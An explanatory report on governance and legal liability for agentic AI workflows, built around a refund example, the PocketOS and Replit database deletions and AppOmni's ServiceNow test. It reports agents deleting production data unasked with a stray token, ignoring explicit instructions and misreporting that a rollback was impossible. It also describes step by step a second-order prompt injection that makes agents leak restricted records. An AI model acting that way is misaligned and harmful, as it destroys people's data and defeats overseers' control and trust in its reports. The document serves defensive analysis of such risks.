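# Governance and liability for AI agent workflows that combine rules engines, model calls and applications

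## How an agentic workflow divides its steps, and who answers for them

An agentic workflow is a multi-step process in which at least one AI model chooses or carries out steps and passes work to other software. Organisations use these workflows to answer customers, process orders and maintain their own computer systems, often with no person involved between steps. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the software may do, and the law has to determine who pays when it causes unintended harm. These questions are linked because the settings that limit a workflow and the logs it produces are also much of the evidence in a later dispute.

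### The parts of a workflow

A rules engine is software that applies fixed conditions and gives the same result for the same input. It keeps those conditions separate from the rest of the program, so staff can change them without rewriting other code. A model call sends text or data to an AI model, which returns an answer or a proposed action that may vary between runs on the same input. Applications are the ordinary programs that act on the result, such as a payment system or a database. The orchestrator selects which step runs next, and it may be fixed code or a model.

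The UK government's guidance on agentic AI, in its *AI Insights* series, contrasts those two kinds of orchestrator with the example of an online order. Conventional software creates the order, adds the items, takes payment and sends the goods for distribution, always in the sequence a programmer wrote. In an agentic system, a model chooses from a set of capabilities, each described in ordinary language. It might compare prices, back-order a missing item or offer a discount for a later delivery. The choice depends on the descriptions, so if someone mislabels the pricing tool as a weather forecast, the model will choose the wrong tool, a fault that a coded sequence does not have. According to the guidance, a model does not need to work out a sequence that is already known. A central controller can impose the usual order of steps and leave the model to choose functions within them.

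Who picks the path also matters for security. Zhou and Zhang's survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that conventional systems keep their control logic separate from untrusted data. An agent, by contrast, works out its path as it runs, from text that mixes its owner's instructions with whatever it has just read. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction.

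### A refund, step by step

An online shop, for example, might use an agentic workflow to refund customers for damaged goods. A customer writes that a 140-euro coffee machine arrived cracked. A model reads the complaint and extracts the order number, the amount and the reason. A rules engine checks the amount against a limit of 200 euros, and claims above the limit go to an employee. A model then compares the complaint with the shop's refund policy and proposes a full refund, a partial refund or a refusal. A payment application sends the money, and a customer database records the refund. The orchestrator here is fixed code that runs the steps in this order.

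Each step has its own rule-maker, credential and record. The credential is usually a token, a secret string that software presents to prove it may use a service.

| Step | Who set the rule | Who holds the credential | What the log should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the complaint | Shop staff, who wrote the prompt | Orchestrator: a token for the model service and read access to the inbox | Complaint, model version, extracted order number and amount |
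| Rules engine checks the 200-euro limit | The shop's finance department | Rules engine: read access to the order record | Amount, version of the rule, pass or fail |
| Model proposes a decision | Customer-service managers, who wrote the refund policy | Orchestrator: a token for the model service | Policy text, proposal, reason given |
| Payment application pays | Finance department, through the account settings | Payment application: a token for the shop's payment account | Amount, recipient, time, payment identifier, outcome |
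| Database records the refund | The database administrator | Orchestrator: write access to the refund table only | Old and new entry, component that made the change |

Even this arrangement has gaps, mostly between the steps. The rules engine might take the amount from the model's reading of the complaint instead of the order record. If the model misreads 1,400 euros as 140, the engine will pass the wrong amount even though its rule is correct. Or the check might work properly, but the model might then propose a payment of 1,400 euros. Because the check came before the proposal, nothing in the sequence stops the payment unless the payment application applies the limit again.

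Zhou and Zhang describe the same kind of loss with email. A user allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient. The system turns this permission into a general credential for sending mail, which drops both restrictions, and the mail service correctly validates it. A payment token with no ceiling would lose the 200-euro rule in the same way. They propose a general test that the credentials and checks must allow only effects that the approved policy permits.

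Retries can lead to duplicate payments. If the payment application does not answer and the orchestrator tries again, the customer may receive 280 euros, because the first payment may have gone through. The usual remedy is to keep the same identifier across attempts so that the payment service can recognise the repeat. According to Zhou and Zhang, this works less well when a model controls the retry, because the model may alter the request, split it or switch tools, making the repeat unrecognisable. Agents can also exceed a limit by delegating. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two other agents and lets each buy one, so they buy two in total while each stays within its own limit. A shared record prevents this by requiring an agent to reserve the item before buying it.

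### How errors accumulate

Suppose a workflow has 20 steps, each right 99% of the time, and that the steps are independent, so that an error at one changes nothing about the odds at the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818

If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all the steps in a 20-step process are right about 82% of the time, so nearly one run in five has at least one error. On the same assumptions, the five-step refund is right about 95% of the time and a 100-step process about 37%. For a 20-step process to be right 99% of the time, each step would need to be right about 99.95% of the time.

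The 82% figure assumes that steps fail independently, which is a simplification. The two model calls in the refund may well use the same model, and an odd phrase in the complaint that causes an error in one call will probably cause an error in the other. Errors are then concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs are clean. The share of clean runs would be 99% if all 20 steps always failed together and 80% if no two steps ever failed in the same run, so 82% is close to the worst case.

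The calculation is less informative about how bad the other runs are. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, use "failure cascade" for cases in which agents further down the chain are more vulnerable than those above them, for instance because one confused agent sends them poor messages. The UK government's companion guidance on agentic workflows, also in *AI Insights*, warns that model errors compound across agents. One misread order number can make the decision, the payment and the database entry wrong, even though each of those steps worked correctly. A later step can also catch an earlier error, as when the rules engine looks up the real price and rejects the claim.

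A single figure of 99% also doesn't fit every step. A rules engine with a wrong rule is wrong every time that rule applies, which at least makes the fault easy to reproduce. Model calls are least reliable when inputs are rare or data is thin. The guidance on agentic AI gives the example of an order dated 29 February, and a test set may contain very few such orders.

### Instructions, permissions and oversight

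The line "Never refund more than 200 euros" in a prompt is an instruction. The model will usually follow it, but a confusing complaint or a prompt injection may cause it to issue a larger refund. The permission boundary, by contrast, is the set of actions and data that a credential or platform technically allows, whatever the agent's instructions. If the payment account blocks any refund above 200 euros, the agent can't issue one, however a complaint is worded. Permissions much broader than the instructions can go unnoticed for months, until an agent makes a mistake. In the PocketOS deletion, the token allowed more than the task needed.

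A credential can also technically permit actions that no one has authorised. A token may still be valid after another agent has spent the budget or the owner has withdrawn consent. Text can also inform a decision without having the authority to change the rules. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a trusted directory lists Alice as the permitted recipient of a report, while a retrieved document contains a request to copy in Bob. The directory helps the agent carry out the user's wishes, whereas following the document would mean a new disclosure that the user never approved. By the same reasoning, a complaint containing the sentence "your manager has agreed to 900 euros" is at most a reason to ask the manager.

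Oversight concerns who can see what the workflow does and who can stop it. An approval gate stops the workflow until a person or a separate system agrees. In the refund example, the gate applies to refunds above 200 euros. An audit trail records which component did what, when, on whose authority and with what result. *AI Insights* recommends logging function calls and state changes as standard practice in any agentic system, partly because engineers may otherwise be unable to tell which route a run took. Even a full log may not show who was acting. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* notes that many agents inherit the credentials of a person or another system, which creates gaps in attribution. If the refund agent logs in as the head of customer service, the log will attribute the agent's refunds to that person.

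### Excessive agency

OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for the condition in which an agent's mistake can do more damage than it should. The definition in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, whether the model made up a fact, was successfully attacked or went wrong for some other reason. The fault lies in the system around the model, which acted on the bad output, and OWASP traces it to too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy.

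One of its examples is an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. The developer picks a ready-made extension that can both read and send messages. An attacker then sends an email instructing the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. Any one of three changes would have stopped the attack. An extension that can only read mail would remove the excess function, a login with read-only access would remove the excess permission, and a rule that the user must press "send" on every message would remove the excess autonomy.

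In the refund workflow, an extension that can close customer accounts as well as look them up has an excess function. A database login that can alter every table has excess permissions if the step only writes to the refund table. An agent that can pay 5,000 euros without asking anyone has excess autonomy. The general remedy for the first two is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task needs. Zhou and Zhang argue that this has to start with the choice of plan, which is earlier than most people suppose. For example, an agent might prepare a report from approved records on the company's own machines, or it might pull a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require every permission it uses, but the report can be prepared without the extra access.

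OWASP also advises that the downstream system, such as the payment application, should check every request and decide whether the action is allowed, rather than leaving that decision to the model. It lists logging and rate limits separately, as measures that reduce damage but don't prevent it, although organisations rely heavily on the audit trail.

OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models placed excessive agency sixth. It is third in the 2026 edition, according to Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, in a statement that OWASP (2026) published with the list. Bargury said the 2026 edition was the first to weigh expert rankings against a large body of real incidents, and that the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in the ranking.

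### The parties and the legal routes

A single bad refund can involve several parties. The model developer trained the model. The agent-product maker built the customer-service agent, usually on another company's model. A platform may host the agent or connect it to other services. The deployer, here the shop, puts the workflow to use and gives it access to the shop's systems. The user is the person who gives the workflow tasks or relies on its answers, such as the customer with the cracked coffee machine. The injured third party may have had no dealings with any of them, such as someone whose home address the agent sends to a stranger. One organisation can fill several of these roles. For example, a shop that builds its own agent is both maker and deployer.

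The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* concludes that English law can generally deal with AI harm that nobody caused deliberately, without a new liability regime. The July 2026 statement does not bind the courts, but leading practitioners drafted it. American law differs from state to state, though claims there are broadly similar.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A shop that gave its refund agent an unlimited payment token would be an obvious defendant. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports the taskforce's view that careless users of AI and developers of narrow applications are likely to be liable, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually is not liable for uses that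 it could not foresee. When an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, the taskforce thinks the developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Proof may be difficult because the claimant must normally show that the loss would not have happened but for the careless act, and with an opaque system nobody may be able to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Gabison and Xian observe that some American courts might then infer carelessness from the harm itself, which would bring negligence close to strict liability, where the claimant does not have to prove carelessness.

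Product liability is usually strict, but the claimant still has to show a defect, which in American law may lie in the manufacture, the design or the warnings. To prove a design defect, the claimant usually has to identify a safer alternative that was practical and affordable, and least privilege looks like a good candidate. It is less certain whether software is a product. American courts treat this as a question of fact, and negligence generally applies to services instead. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is likely to reach AI mainly where it forms part of a physical product, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). A refund agent that exists only as software would probably fall outside the Act, and where nobody was at fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning the victim bears it. The Law Commission is reviewing this area,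 and European Union law has its own rules on defective software, logs and oversight.

Businesses in the supply chain mostly settle liability among themselves by contract. The shop's agreement with the agent-product maker may promise a level of performance, cap the maker's liability or require one side to reimburse the other. Makers have reason to press for caps because they cannot foresee how each customer will use the agent. These terms do not bind people outside the agreement, who can still sue in negligence. If a court cannot separate the causes of a loss, it may hold each defendant liable for all of it, and the contracts then govern how the defendants divide the compensation owed.

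In the law of agency, a principal agrees that another person, the agent, will act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent consents. The agent's acts can then bind the principal. An "AI agent" is not an agent in this sense, because software is not a legal person and cannot hold rights, owe duties or consent. Even the usual test of actual authority, which Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces, depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Because software is not a legal person, it also cannot be a defendant, and it has no assets from which to pay damages. The law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it.

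This matters most for vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong. Gabison and Xian think a similar rule may suit increasingly autonomous agents, though they accept that present systems cannot enter a true agency relationship. The English taskforce rules out vicarious liability for the AI system itself, but an employer remains liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. On the taskforce's view, someone harmed by the refund agent must usually find fault in how people chose the agent, what access they gave it or how they monitored it. A shop that presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf may also have to answer for the chatbot's statements.

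Courts have so far been unreceptive to attempts to blame the software. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers and their firm after they cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them for weeks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bore no responsibility, because the lawyers had the duty to give the court accurate information. A related California statute, Civil Code section 1714.46, has since January 2026 barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still contest causation and foreseeability.

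## The PocketOS deletion: a token that allowed more than the task needed

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Railway, a cloud hosting company, stored the database. PocketOS and Railway each published an account within days. The accounts agree on nearly everything the agent did but differ on why it was able to delete the database.

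### Nine seconds

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes away from the production system that customers use. Founder Jer Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.

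The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to send Railway commands. The request contained the token, the delete command and the volume's identifier. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted both the volume, which held production data, and its backups. By Crane's count, this took nine seconds. Some later retellings get the credential wrong. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud, but both first-hand accounts describe a Railway token.

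On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS had restored the most recent backup it could access, which was three months old, so every reservation and sign-up since then was missing. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest customers had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected it would take weeks to fix that mismatch.

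More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, later said that the company had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* credits Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with helping to restore it within an hour, which must have started when Cooper stepped in, given Crane's earlier wait. Because the data was recovered, the harm was mainly disruption and emergency work, and most of it fell on small businesses that had never dealt with Railway or Cursor.

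### What the agent wrote afterwards

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this reply a confession and treats it as testimony, but a language model given a record of a disaster and asked to explain it will usually produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches the process that led to the action. The agent may well have deleted the volume because of a wrong guess about staging, but its reply can't establish that.

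The reply is more useful for the rule it repeats, which forbids destructive "git" commands unless the user asks for them. Crane says this rule is consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. Git is a program that tracks versions of source code, so a request to a hosting company to delete a volume is not a git command. Most engineers would see that the rule's purpose covered the deletion, even though its wording didn't. For a written rule to prevent a dangerous action, its wording has to cover that action in advance, and the model has to follow it.

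Crane also lists earlier failures of Cursor's safeguards. In one from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A Cursor employee publicly attributed that failure to a bug in enforcing Plan Mode, a setting that Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan. Crane was an angry customer and chose these examples to make a point, but his conclusion that prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" fits the PocketOS deletion, because the token permitted the deletion and Railway's system checked only the token.

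### Did narrower tokens exist?

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full power. Abdelwahab disagreed. Railway offered account tokens for everything in an account, workspace tokens for a single team's workspace, and project tokens that staff could restrict to one environment. Outside apps could also connect through OAuth, a login method that lets the user grant specific permissions. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind.

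The older documentation supports Railway on environments and resources. A copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* from January 2026, more than three months before the deletion, describes project tokens that work only in one environment. But Crane was right about operations, because customers could not create a token limited to managing domains. This remains true in the December 2026 version of Railway's *Public API*.

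A project token might not have prevented the deletion. PocketOS created its token to manage domains for its services, presumably including those in production. A project token for the production environment would have kept the agent out of other projects, but the agent could probably still have deleted the production volume, because Railway documents no way to limit a token by type of action. A token for staging alone would have blocked the deletion, but it couldn't have managed production domains. To follow least privilege, PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, which Railway did not offer.

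The companies also differ on who should have noticed how broad the token was. Crane says that nothing on the token-creation page warned him, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known how much access it gave. Railway had stated in the January documentation that personal tokens reach all of an account's resources, and had told customers not to share them. But Abdelwahab concedes that the page did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access. Railway's tokens had also confused a customer about two years earlier. Posting as pascal on Railway's forum, the customer had assumed that project tokens did not work with the API at all, and learned otherwise only by asking.

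PocketOS could have prevented the problem by reading the documentation, and Railway could have prevented it by making a narrow token the default. PocketOS also left a long-lived token in a file that its coding agent could read, which would have been risky with almost any scope. The equivalent in the refund workflow would be a token that was created to look up past payments but can also send new ones, saved in a folder that the complaint-reading model can open.

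### The other missing barriers

Railway already separated staging from production, but the agent used an account token, which works in every environment. The request identified the volume only by a string of characters that did not mark it as production. If the token had worked only in staging, Railway would have refused the request and the agent's mistake would have done no harm.

The API did not require confirmation either. Crane wants destructive actions to require a step that an agent cannot complete, such as approval by text message or email. Typing the name of a volume would not be enough, because an agent can do that as easily as a person can. An agent could also bypass the confirmation step for deleting volumes in Railway's command-line program, which has an option to skip it. A request sent to the owner's phone would require a person's approval, though people who receive many such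 requests tend to approve them without reading.

A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had long relied on the API to execute commands immediately. Immediate execution was reasonable when a programmer had written and tested each script, but it suited agents poorly because they may choose commands that nobody has reviewed.

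PocketOS lost access to its volume backups because they were tied to the volume itself. Railway's *Backups* still lists the limitation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Such backups help if a programmer corrupts some records, but not if the whole volume is deleted. A customer, tlonny, had raised this danger on Railway's forum well before the incident, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, worried that accidentally wiping production would delete the backups too. Railway also kept "disaster backups" offsite, and Abdelwahab says that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane could see neither the offsite copies nor any promise of how quickly Railway would restore from them. PocketOS had no recent copy of its own outside Railway.

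### Railway's fixes

According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, published on 1 May 2026, the API now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, as the website already did. Railway also delayed deleting the volumes' backups and promised to make token scope clearer.

| Barrier | Position on 24 April | Railway's later change | Effect on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token scope | Account-wide token; no limit by type of action | Promised a clearer choice of token | Could stop the loss, if staff pick a token that cannot delete production data |
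| Staging apart from production | Separate environments, but the token reached both | No new limit on account tokens | Would not stop the loss |
| Confirmation | None in the API | No approval step announced for API deletions | Would not stop the loss |
| Delayed deletion | Website only | 48 hours in the API too | Makes the loss reversible |
| Backups stored apart | Offsite copies that the customer could not see | Delayed deletion of volume backups | Makes the loss reversible |

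With the new delay, the agent's request would still have taken PocketOS offline, but Crane could have undone the deletion himself instead of waiting more than 30 hours for an answer. The delay is a large improvement for a database whose absence everyone notices, but it helps less with one that people rarely open, since a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon is gone for good by Sunday afternoon. It may also not cover wiped volumes. In May 2026, a reply to muckenhammer-create in *Production Data Loss* offered the 48-hour window only for deleted ones.

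Railway has also built access routes for agents, including a server for AI tools that uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects to share and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue" there is too strong, because the fixed tools limit an agent only while it uses that server. The PocketOS agent got round Railway's existing protections by finding an old token and calling the API directly.

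Staging each change for review looks more dependable. In May 2026, danniel-porto complained in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own agent had erased a volume. But in an automated reply, Railway pointed out that the user's screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded", meaning they had never taken effect. Railway says its command-line program now also blocks AI agents from deleting individual files from a volume.

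Customers who want to give an agent read-only access still have limited options. Apps that connect through OAuth can request "viewer" access, but Railway's ordinary tokens have no such setting. In August 2026, dimau asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, and the accepted answer was that none existed. It suggested using Railway's server for AI tools and giving the agent written instructions to ask before doing anything destructive, though PocketOS had also relied on written instructions.

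### Replit, nine months earlier

A similar deletion happened in July 2025 at Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs the business community SaaStr, had told the agent to make no changes during a code freeze. It deleted his production database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it. This is another reason to distrust an agent's explanation of its own mistake.

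In both cases, a written prohibition failed to stop the agent, work on a system under development could reach production data, and the owner eventually recovered the data. But Replit's agent had access to the production database as part of its normal setup, whereas Cursor's agent used a credential that PocketOS had not intended for it. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, which would have prevented Lemkin's loss. Railway's main fix made deletion reversible.

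Two well-publicised failures are weak evidence of how often agents delete things, because the many uneventful runs attract no attention. In September 2026, after the PocketOS deletion, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an agent running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### Who could recover from whom

Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel. Neither his account nor Railway's mentions a claim or a settlement. Under the contracts, much of the loss would probably stay with PocketOS and its customers.

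The rental businesses' most direct claim is against PocketOS. It sold them the service, chose the agent, left the token where the agent could find it and kept no recent backup elsewhere. Under California's statute on autonomous AI, PocketOS could not argue in its defense that the agent had acted on its own. It could rely on any limits on liability in its customer contracts, and Railway's recovery of the data would reduce the damages.

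The rental businesses could also sue Railway, Anysphere or Anthropic in negligence, free of any contractual caps. Their main obstacle would be the economic loss rule, under which American courts generally refuse negligence claims for financial losses unless the claimant has also suffered injury or property damage. Lost bookings and a day of emergency work are financial losses. Whether lost data counts as damaged property is less settled, and here the data was recovered.

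PocketOS's own claim against Railway would start with their contract, which neither account identifies. Under Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), last updated in January, a large customer is responsible for all use of its access and for making its own backups. Neither side can recover for lost data, lost business or the cost of recovering data, and total liability cannot exceed what the customer paid Railway in the previous 12 months. If Railway breaks its promise to maintain reasonable security safeguards and does not fix the breach, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract. Railway's *Terms of Service*, which cover ordinary accounts, also cap damages, and they send disputes to arbitration and rule out class actions.

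The enterprise caps do not apply to gross negligence, which in California means a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. PocketOS could point out that Railway had a 48-hour delay on deletions on its website but not in its API, that customers had already complained about the backups, and that Railway was promoting its tools for AI agents the day before the deletion. Railway would answer that it had documented what the token could do, offered narrower tokens and kept the offsite copies it used to restore the data. On these facts, ordinary negligence seems arguable, but gross negligence looks hard to prove.

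If a rental business won damages from Railway, Railway could try to recover the money from PocketOS, provided PocketOS had accepted the enterprise agreement. That agreement requires customers to reimburse Railway for third-party claims that result from the customer's negligence, and the cap does not limit this duty.

PocketOS would probably recover very little from Anysphere. The September 2026 version of Cursor's *Terms of Service* limits Anysphere's liability to the fees paid in the previous six months or 100 dollars, whichever is greater. A company paying 200 dollars a month could therefore recover at most 1,200 dollars, and nothing for lost profits. Customers who switch on automatic execution, which lets Cursor run code without asking, also accept all the risks, expressly including data loss. That clause was already in force in April, according to a summary of the terms captured five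 days after the deletion by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms of service. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had switched the feature on, which would be one of the first things to establish in a dispute. Larger customers may have a separate agreement that replaces these terms.

PocketOS might argue instead that Cursor's marketing misled it. Crane quotes documentation saying that guardrails "can stop" commands that might destroy production systems. Anysphere would no doubt reply that "can" is not a guarantee. Such a guardrail would also have had to recognise an ordinary web request as a deletion.

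PocketOS reached Anthropic's model through Cursor, whose *Master Services Agreement* classes the makers of AI models as Cursor's own technology suppliers. Without a contract with Anthropic, PocketOS would need a claim in negligence or product liability, and the economic loss rule would again be an obstacle. Anthropic would struggle to argue that coding was an unforeseeable use of its model, but it could argue that the companies that controlled the token, the approval settings and the delete command had safer alternatives. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and left the model's share of responsibility for a later article.

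### Insurance exclusions

Insurance might have filled some of these gaps, but insurers have been narrowing their cover for AI. In January 2026, new optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard policy forms that Verisk, an insurance data company, writes for American insurers. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and reputational or advertising harm arising from generative AI. That exclusion would probably have made little difference to PocketOS, because standard general liability policies already exclude most losses of electronic data.

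An exclusion drafted by the insurer W. R. Berkley in 2025 would matter more. It applies to directors' liability, errors-and-omissions and fiduciary policies, and excludes claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. Software companies normally rely on errors-and-omissions insurance when customers sue over a failed service, so if PocketOS's policy contained this exclusion, the company would have to pay for its own defence. A cyber policy might still cover lost income and the cost of restoring data. But some cyber policies cover only an attack or a defined system failure, and an insurer could argue that a deletion made with a valid token and a working delete command was neither.

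## ServiceNow's assistants: one agent steered into using another's access

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database got its excess access from a stray token, while an agent on ServiceNow could get it through another agent. Large organisations use ServiceNow to handle IT faults, staff requests and other internal work. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that someone with almost no rights on the platform could plant text in a record and have an administrator's agents act on it. ServiceNow's AI product, Now Assist, runs its agents on the same system as the customer's business rules and applications, so a misdirected agent may be able to change records that many other processes rely on.

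### The planted ticket

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research on this kind of software, ran the test. As AppOmni describes it, Costello made several agents available in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and summarises tickets that report IT faults. Another can read, create and update records in a large group of related tables. Costello then created an account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket. Hidden in the ticket's description were instructions asking for the contents of a restricted ticket.

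The administrator later gave the first agent a routine job involving the planted ticket. The agent read the description, and the platform brought in the record-editing agent, which copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's access rules would have blocked a direct request from the attacker, and its protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and, where the system could send outside email, to email data out.

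AppOmni calls this a second-order prompt injection. The attacker leaves text where an agent working for somebody else will read it, rather than prompting the agent directly. Any agent that reads a field filled in by another person is exposed, including most agents that handle tickets, complaints or email.

Filters have trouble with such text because a model can't reliably tell which of the words it reads it should treat as instructions. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent separation. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), mostly ones that filter inputs, reword prompts or retrain the model. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had found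 attack success rates near zero. ServiceNow's filter was not among the 12, but its failure in Costello's test is consistent with these results.

### Behaviour that ServiceNow intended

Three default settings let the agents find each other. Both language models that customers could choose for conversations supported "agent discovery", in which an orchestrator looks for the most suitable agent to finish a task. The platform put all agents published to the same channel into one team, and it marked each agent as discoverable when a customer published it. A company could therefore connect a harmless agent that read tickets to a powerful one that edited records without anyone deciding to.

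According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security staff confirmed that they intended this behaviour, and they clarified the documentation. Costello also told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI". The default settings alone were not enough for the attack, which AppOmni says works only if the agents' tools run without supervision. A customer who required approval for every change to a record would therefore have had a chance to stop it.

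In Costello's test, the human attacker had few privileges. Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of whoever starts the interaction, so both agents had the administrator's rights, and checking their logins would have found nothing wrong. The agent that read the ticket gained the use of the other agent's tool for editing records. The summary in TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* instead describes malicious agents with few privileges using agents with more.

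AppOmni recommends supervision for any tool that can change records or send email, and separate teams that each contain only the agents needed for one kind of task. It also recommends monitoring. AppOmni sells monitoring, and on 19 November 2025 it announced a product that blocks prompt injection in Now Assist (AppOmni, 2025), so it had a commercial reason to publicise the danger. But ServiceNow's customers can change the supervision and team settings without buying anything, and AppOmni describes its test in enough detail for them to check the claim on their own systems.

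ServiceNow's answer would also matter in a lawsuit, although AppOmni reports no real victim. A customer who lost data this way could argue that the design was careless, since ServiceNow's answer confirms that the company chose the defaults. The customer could hardly argue that the product had malfunctioned. The obvious safer alternative is to keep an agent hidden from other agents until the customer connects them. ServiceNow would ask why the customer let a record-editing tool run unsupervised on an administrator's account. As in the PocketOS case, any liability cap in the contract might matter more than either side's argument.

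### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a component with legitimate access that someone without that access induces to use it for them. Norm Hardy used it in a 1988 paper about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a directory that also held the company's billing file. A user who had no access to that file gave its name as the place to save debugging output. The operating system permitted this because the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

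The ticket attack has the same structure. At each step, the platform could correctly confirm that the administrator was allowed to read the restricted ticket and edit the planted one, but it did not establish whose instructions the agents were following. Zhou and Zhang make a related point about boundaries between services, where permission to read a document need not include permission to pass it on.

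The refund workflow would become vulnerable if the shop replaced its fixed orchestrator with a model and added an agent that looks up and edits customer records. Suppose the complaint-reading agent can open only the inbox, the records agent can open every account, and both run under the login of the head of customer service. A customer hides a request for another customer's address in a complaint about a cracked coffee machine. The reading agent has no access to addresses, so it passes the request to the records agent, which receives it under a valid login and answers. The shop's reply then gives the address to a customer who only had permission to write to the shop.

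The original workflow is much harder to abuse this way because fixed code calls each step. A planted complaint could still supply a false order number, so the shop should check that the order belongs to the person complaining.

### Shrinking authority at each handoff

The general remedy is a rule about delegation: an agent's authority at each handoff should be no larger than its delegator's and no larger than the subtask needs. In terms of sets, the agent receives the intersection of the two:

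authority received = delegator's authority ∩ subtask's needs

Suppose an employee at the shop has five permissions when starting a refund case: to read this complaint (C), to read this customer's order (O), to read other customers' orders (X), to pay up to 140 euros to the card used for this order (P), and to edit customer accounts (E). The case then passes through three agents.

| Step | Delegator's authority | Subtask's needs | Authority received |
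|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Complaint agent handles the case | {C, O, X, P, E} | {C, O, P} | {C, O, P} |
| 2. Refund agent settles the amount and pays | {C, O, P} | {O, P} | {O, P} |
| 3. Records agent confirms the price paid | {O, P} | {O} | {O} |

The records agent may be able to open every account when it works for other people, but here it can read only one order. Even if planted text leads it to conclude that it also needs other customers' orders (X), its access is still {O, P} ∩ {O, X} = {O}, because the refund agent never had X to pass on.

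The first handoff is weaker because the employee does hold X. If the complaint agent could define its own needs after reading the complaint, an attacker could get X added, and the agent would receive {C, O, X, P}. A person or fixed code therefore has to set the needs before any model reads the customer's text. The ServiceNow test shows why the second half of the rule is essential. An administrator can do nearly everything, so a limit based only on the delegator's authority would have blocked nothing, while a limit based on the job of summarising one ticket would have blocked the copying.

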